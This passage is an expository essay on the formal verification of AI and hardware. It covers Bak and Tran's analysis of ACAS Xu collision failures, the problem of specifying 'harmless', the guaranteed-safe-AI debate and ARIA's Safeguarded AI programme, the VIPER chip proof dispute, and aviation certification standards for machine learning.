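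### Searching backwards from a collision

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but a collision depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the motion together to determine whether two aircraft that start more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart can come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

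The assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship keeps its speed and follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A real system would face much worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

The search starts from the near-collisions and works backwards. Suppose two aircraft are 300 feet apart and the last advisory was "weak right". Undoing one second of flight with a weak right turn shows where both aircraft must have been. The program then runs the networks on that earlier situation. If none of them would have advised "weak right" there, this history is impossible and the program drops it. Otherwise, it goes back another second and repeats the check, until it runs out of possible histories or reaches a starting distance of more than 60,760 feet.

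There are infinitely many near-collisions, so Bak and Tran divided them into 1,267,200 groups and followed each group as a set. They also rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This leaves finitely many inputs, as in the brute-force proof for the Max-of-4 networks, so the program only has to run the networks, without analyzing their ReLUs. When it finds a path to a near-collision, it replays the path without rounding the inputs. If the near-collision doesn't occur in the replay, the program halves the grid steps and tries again.

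It usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one failure, an intruder flying at 1,113 feet per second approaches an ownship flying at 140. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range might fix this.

In another, more worrying failure, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the ownship, flying at 114 feet per second, is already clear of its path. The system correctly advises "clear of conflict" for seven seconds, then advises right turns for almost a minute. These turns bring the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft end up 254 feet apart. Based on the published starting positions, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight.

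A third case may come from the way the inputs encode direction. An intruder directly behind the ownship is at both −180 and 180 degrees, so a tiny movement can make θ jump from one end of its range to the other. In a 159-second encounter with a slow intruder, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" just as θ made this jump, and the aircraft later nearly collided.

Random simulation is a poor way to find these cases. Under the same ideal assumptions, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of about 17 near-collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. Across 150 million simulations, the slowest intruder in any same-altitude near-collision flew at 928 feet per second, while the backward search found a near-collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

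Bak and Tran proved safety for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. However, the proof covers the networks with rounded inputs, not the original ones. It also checks for near-collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks, since this would take them less than half a second. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

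These results concern an early prototype, and they do not show whether the original table would have done any better.

### How the properties can hold while the system fails

None of the ten properties applies at any moment of the encounter in which the system turns the ownship into danger. Six apply only when the ownship flies at 600 feet per second or faster, and here it flies at 114. Two others apply only to aircraft at different altitudes. Properties 5 and 6 require the aircraft to fly in almost exactly opposite directions, which these never do. A verifier could therefore prove all ten properties for a repaired set of networks that still fails in this encounter.

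Even where properties 3 and 5 apply, the network's advice comes too late to prevent a near-collision at the same altitude. Under property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship at most about 22 feet sideways, so the aircraft will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. Property 5 covers distances of 250 to 400 feet, which already count as near-collisions.

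Extending property 3 to longer distances would help but would not be enough. A controller that alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" every second would satisfy the extended property, because it would never advise "clear of conflict". But the turns would cancel out, and the ownship would fly almost straight at the intruder.

Katz and colleagues did not prove, or claim to prove, that the controller was safe. They wanted to rule out unnecessary turns and inconsistent advice, and left the question of whether the advice prevents collisions to future work.

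Mathematicians seldom face this problem with famous conjectures. The four-colour problem was over a century old when Appel and Haken solved it, and generations of mathematicians had agreed on what it meant. Formalising such a theorem takes care, but the formal statement can be checked against one that mathematicians already accept. A counterexample also disproves a conjecture, whereas the 35 counterexamples to property 2 only showed that the engineers had specified the wrong property.

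The property "the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other" is about as clear as a mathematical conjecture, but proving it requires assumptions about how aircraft fly and what the intruder will do. These assumptions can be wrong even when the property is right.

### What a small region around a test image covers

Local robustness can be stated exactly without a model of the world, but it covers only images very close to a test image, and hardly any of the new photographs a system sees in use will be that close. In the competition example from the first section, each pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its range, or 0.8%. Making the whole photograph 1% brighter exceeds that limit, as does almost any movement of the camera.

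The verifier proved that 66% of 10,000 test images keep their correct label. If new images come from the same source, we can estimate statistically that about 66% of them will too, give or take a percentage point. No verifier checks this assumption about the source, and a different camera or a change in the weather could make it false.

Local robustness better fits a narrow threat, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to an image to fool the classifier. It also makes sense for sensor errors. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five points. At three of them, changing every input by up to 0.1 could not alter the advice. At the other two, the limit was between 0.025 and 0.05.

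They also proposed a global version, which requires every pair of nearby inputs to get similar scores. It cannot require the same advisory for both inputs, because a network that gives more than one advisory must switch between them somewhere. Proving the global version means reasoning about two copies of the network at once, and they managed this only for small networks.

### Why "harmless" is hard to define

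Many of the properties people most want from AI systems are harder to state than collision avoidance. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice, and their discussion supports a strong argument that no usable formal version exists:

1. Whether advice is harmful depends on what happens after someone follows it, so a definition in terms of the chatbot's words alone will not work.
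2. A definition in terms of consequences needs a very detailed model of the world, including the people who receive the advice.
3. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful avoids this, but then someone has to extract beliefs reliably from a network, which nobody knows how to do.
4. People disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm, so even a perfect model would not settle every case.

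An easily measured substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may match people's judgements in ordinary use. But a capable system that optimises for the substitute will tend to find the cases where the two differ.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept these difficulties and suggest several ways around them. Engineers can prove something stricter than necessary, such as that a system has no incentive to influence the outside world. They can also define safety for a whole system when they cannot define it for a part. For example, nobody can write down what makes an image show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to state. A specification can also include a trained network that recognises harm, or AI could help people write and criticise specifications.

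The whole-system approach is the most convincing of these, and Bak and Tran's analysis is a small example of it. Using a trained network to define harm is much weaker, because the proof would show only that the chatbot never does anything that network labels harmful, and somebody would have to verify that network too.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that nearly every approach to AI safety has to formalise its goals. This is a fair point when comparing research programmes. But people expect more from a proof than from a test, so a proof of the wrong property can do more damage.

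### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Guaranteed safe AI, proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which provides evidence that the system meets the specification according to the model. In Bak and Tran's work, the world model is the equations of flight plus an intruder that never turns, the specification is the 500-foot rule, and the verifier is the backward search.

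The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and one step per second, this lower bound is 94% for a minute-long encounter but practically zero for a day.

Where behaviour is hard to predict, they suggest modelling a range of possible actions and proving the property for all of them. This is sound, but it can make the property false. If the model lets a faster intruder chase the ownship, no advice can guarantee safety. Someone then has to decide which manoeuvres to exclude, and the proof does not cover the excluded ones.

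Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, so they can cover at most a rough approximation of the physical world over a short time. Engineers formally verified the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover, but this ruled out only certain software faults and proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

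The serious threats are also harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving an arbitrary DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. For misinformation, it is unclear whose minds to model, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

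A reader's comment on the same page objects that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, for example, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of sequences rather than simulating the body. The objection is only partly right. A list would not cover a new pathogen, and Dickson also quotes them as hoping to keep the "risk of harmful applications" below a set bound, which does require a model of harm.

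Supporters of formal methods also reply that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, since engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes software that extracted an algorithm for addition from a trained network and rewrote it as ordinary code, which the team then proved correct for all numbers. This avoids verifying the network itself. But addition has an exact specification, so the example doesn't address the harder problem of verifying systems for tasks that lack one.

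Designing for verification works best when the property concerns the system itself. A proof can show that a program never leaks a password because the formal model includes both the program and the password. Proving that the program never damages anything else on the internet would require a model of everything else on the internet. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar distinction in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supporting the use of AI to write verified software but denying that this can replace other work on AI safety.

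### What the programmes had delivered by 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple originally directed the programme, which began in 2024 with the aim of running AI in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks these guarantees.

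Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme cancelled its machine-learning part because general AI models were improving so quickly that specialised ones no longer seemed worth funding. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into software tools for modelling and proof, and will end in late 2027.

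ARIA also dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids. It is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can produce proofs for real software and hardware, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page. ARIA accepted applications for this funding until July 2026, so the projects had little time to produce results by the end of that year. The team behind the page's featured physical-world project, on drug supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses. This is useful preparation, but it does not guarantee anything about a working AI system.

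ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of writing specifications, but they moved the programme towards problems that are easier to specify. Verified software has a good record on such problems. Ammann cites an earlier US programme whose verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, among them a manned helicopter.

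Of the three parts of guaranteed safe AI, proof search has advanced the most, as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. Ammann expects that as AI does more of this work, trust in the results will depend more on the specifications and assumptions that people still have to check. The programme is therefore funding tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions in specifications. Such a tool could have shown the ACAS Xu engineers that property 5 applies only after the aircraft are already too close.

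## The VIPER chip and aviation rules: who accepts a proof about a machine

A customer, a regulator or a judge may have to decide whether a proof about a machine is good enough. In 1991 the High Court in London came close to deciding this for VIPER, a British microprocessor that its sellers advertised as mathematically proved.

### A chip sold as proved

Three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence, designed VIPER in the 1980s for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. They kept it simple so that they could reason about it. It had few instructions and stopped if it detected an error in its own state.

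Their leader, John Cullyer, wanted a proof that the circuit matched its specification. A direct proof was out of reach, so the team described the chip at four levels and planned to connect them, as Donald MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*:

- The top-level specification gives the effect of each instruction.
- The major-state machine breaks each instruction into steps.
- The block model shows the main components, such as the arithmetic unit, and how they connect.
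- The gate-level description is detailed enough to control the equipment that makes the chip's masks.

Cullyer connected the top two levels with a pencil-and-paper proof in three weeks. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge then formalised the proof in HOL, a forerunner of HOL Light. The formalisation took six person-months and more than a million steps. She next worked out what the block model does for every instruction, but did not finish comparing the results with the specification. By May 1988 she had decided the rest would take a great deal of work for a "dwindling research interest".

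By then VIPER was on the market. Charter Technologies, a small company that sold the software tools for it, had advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. In its promotional text, another company claimed a proof for the gate-level design.

### What Cohn had proved

In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn explains why these claims went too far. Her finished proof covers the order in which VIPER performs its operations but none of its arithmetic. The top two descriptions of the chip use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof holds whatever the unit computes, even if it adds numbers incorrectly.

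The top-level specification also omits what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the memory fails to respond. No proof that relies on this specification can show that VIPER handles those events properly.

The designers supplied the block model partly as a diagram, so Cohn had to write a formal version and guess some connections from matching names. In her first attempt, she swapped two lines and derived plausible results from the wrong description. She later found the mistake only by an unsystematic inspection.

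Cohn also found minor errors in the top two descriptions, but the manufactured chips did not seem to have them. She concluded that the manufacturers had probably worked from different documents. This weakens the proof as evidence about the chips, because correct descriptions give little reason to trust a chip that was built from something else.

She argued more generally that nobody can prove anything about a chip or about a designer's intentions. A proof connects two descriptions, and people have to judge whether one describes the chip and the other describes what the designers wanted. She still wanted engineers to pursue verification, but asked them to state which levels a proof connects, which behaviours it leaves out and what it assumes.

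### A lawsuit without a ruling

NASA commissioned a review of the proof from Computational Logic, a company in Texas. Its reviewers, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, accepted only Cohn's proof connecting the top two levels as formal. For the gate level, the VIPER team had relied on simulation and case-by-case checks. Brock and Hunt objected that nobody had proved that the list of cases was complete or that the translation between the two description languages was correct. They described VIPER as "intensively simulated and informally checked". Although their company was developing its own verified chip, Cullyer wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of their draft.

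VIPER sold badly for other reasons too. It was slow, and customers preferred familiar processors, even ones with known bugs. By the time Charter sued the Ministry in January 1991, one defence project and an Australian railway-crossing system had adopted it. Charter alleged, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The Ministry contested this, and Charter went into liquidation before the case reached court.

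Nobody had found a bug in the chips, so the judge would have had to rule on the meaning of "proof". Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, later defended VIPER by arguing that most of mathematics would be unproven if only formal proofs counted. He was right about mathematics, but this is a weak defense of VIPER, because referees can check an informal proof for gaps, and VIPER's reviewers had done so and found some.

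In April 1991 the Ministry issued a standard for safety-critical software that distinguishes formal proofs from "rigorous arguments". In a formal proof, every formula is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas. A rigorous argument is at the level of a paper in a scientific journal, and the Ministry called it "no substitute" for a formal proof. Only the top link of the VIPER proof would have met the stricter definition.

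### Proofs that nobody reads

Proofs about programs are as old as modern computers. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) dates one by Alan Turing to 1948. But two well-known papers argue that such proofs cannot do what their supporters want.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) describe how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. They argue that program proofs are too long and dull to be checked this way. They imagine a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED", which the programmer can believe blindly or not at all. They also predicted that no large real program would ever get this message.

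The paper drew angry replies. One critic refused to accept that "the correctness of a theorem is to be decided by a general election". Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical methods in programming, called the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages", but agreed that long formal proofs are unconvincing and preferred short ones that people can understand. Leslie Lamport, in notes on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, credits the paper with some excellent observations but objects that it offered a choice between ignoring verification and accepting a naive, completely unrealistic version of it.

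The prediction was too pessimistic. By 2009 a team had verified the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025).

De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody reads such proofs, but wrong to conclude that they are worthless. People can instead examine the checker and the statement, and rerun the check. Mathematicians did this for the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and this is also a social process. VIPER's buyers could not do the same. Cohn's paper proposed, crediting K. Hanna with the idea, that verifiers agree on a standard proof format so that a program at another site can check their proofs. SAT solvers now have such formats, but neural network verifiers have no common one.

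### Proofs about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that no deduction can guarantee what a running program will do, because it is a physical process in a particular computer. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

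Cohn says the same about chips, so the dispute is over what follows from the premise. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that physicists also prove theorems about models, then test whether the models fit the world. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

The seL4 developers make no such claim. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, and performance. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended. Paulson also mentions researchers who tested CompCert, a verified C compiler, and found bugs in its unverified parts. If verification had no bearing on how software behaves on physical machines, we would expect to see bugs in the verified parts as well.

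Engineers can also make a model more reliable by getting manufacturers to build machines that match it. MacKenzie describes how a committee did this for floating-point arithmetic between 1977 and 1985. Its members disagreed mainly about how to handle results too small for the normal format. The Digital Equipment Corporation's computers replaced them with zero, while a rival proposal kept them with fewer digits. Suppose the smallest normal number is m, and a program computes (1.5m − m) + m. The difference, 0.5m, is too small for the normal format. Replacing it with zero gives a final answer of m, while keeping it gives the correct answer, 1.5m. The committee chose to keep such results, though some software still replaces them with zero.

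Verification therefore survives Fetzer's objection, but the objection does show that a proof about a deployed network needs to be accompanied by evidence that the hardware and software behave as the proof assumes.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation regulators have long expected developers to trace each line of code to a requirement. Developers can't do this for a trained network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviews the existing standards and explains why developers cannot rely on them for AI.

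The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes its approach, learning assurance, in a concept paper whose second edition appeared in 2024. Developers must define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They must keep the test data separate from the training data, and show that the network performs well on new inputs and stays stable when its inputs change slightly. They must also verify the network again after converting it for the aircraft's hardware. EASA also asks for a safety assessment and explanations that suit the people who use the system.

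A verifier can help most with stability. It cannot show that the data are representative or that pilots will understand the advice. EASA also managed a two-year project on how developers could meet its objectives in practice. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the project with funding from the EU research programme Horizon Europe, and EASA published the results.

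For conventional software, the rules on tools depend on the harm that a faulty tool could do. The main standard, DO-178C, and its companion on tools, DO-330, are strictest about tools that could introduce an error into the aircraft's software, such as code generators. The requirements for a verifier are lighter because it can only fail to detect an error, but they become somewhat stricter if developers use its results to justify skipping other checks. A supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets proofs replace some tests, but developers must justify the method's soundness and every assumption. They would have trouble doing so for a neural network verifier that ignored rounding.

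Developers have to qualify a tool only if they rely on its output without checking it. So if a simple checker confirms every certificate the verifier produces, developers could seek approval for the checker and leave the much larger verifier unqualified.

A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, has been working since 2019 on a standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The committee's members come from industry, regulators and universities. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September. The publication date has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year, but slides from August by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026. EUROCAE has since listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Meanwhile,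 EASA is moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

### When the network changes

De Millo and colleagues also argued that real programs need constant modification, and they saw no reason to believe that a proof would still hold after even one line changed. This argument has held up better than their prediction. An accepted theorem stays the same, as the Kepler conjecture did in the sixteen years between the announcement of its proof and the completion of the formal version. But a company may retrain a neural network every month, and each retraining can change every weight.

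Some of the work survives retraining. The theorem behind a verified checker covers every certificate the checker accepts, so nobody has to prove it again, and the specification can stay the same. Even an old certificate may still work if it has enough slack. In the two-ReLU network from the first section, the multipliers (1, 1) refuted y ≥ 1.5 in both branches. Suppose retraining changes the output from y = a + b to y = 1.2a + 1.2b. In the branch where x ≥ 0, the old multipliers now give

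0.2a + x + 1.2b − y = 0.

Since a and x are at most 1, b is 0 and y is at least 1.5, the left-hand side is at most −0.3 and the contradiction remains. The other branch gives the same bound. If the new weights were 1.6, the left-hand side could reach 0.1 and the check would correctly fail, because y could then reach 1.6.

Retraining a large network can easily use up this slack, and then the verifier has to search again. This takes much less work than repeating a proof like seL4's. For ACAS Xu, the searches that gave answers on nine of the ten properties took about 244 hours of computing, and nobody had to write a proof by hand. But the new search might run out of time or find a counterexample, so a company cannot be sure it will have a certificate by its release date.

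EASA's concept paper avoids the problem of networks that change after approval by covering only those that stay fixed. Aircraft makers can accept this because they already expect to seek approval for changes. A company that competes by releasing better models every few months would lose much more by waiting for approval. Charter was under similar pressure because it had to sell VIPER while the proof was unfinished. Cohn had no research reason to finish the proof.

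Deadlines also put developers under pressure to change the specification. De Millo and colleagues point out that checking a program against its specification means little if people keep adjusting each to fit the other. When 35 of the ACAS Xu networks violated property 2, the developers decided that the property was wrong. They may well have been right, but a team that has to release a retrained network next week has a strong reason to reach the same conclusion whenever a network violates a property. Someone outside that team should therefore have to approve any change to the specification.
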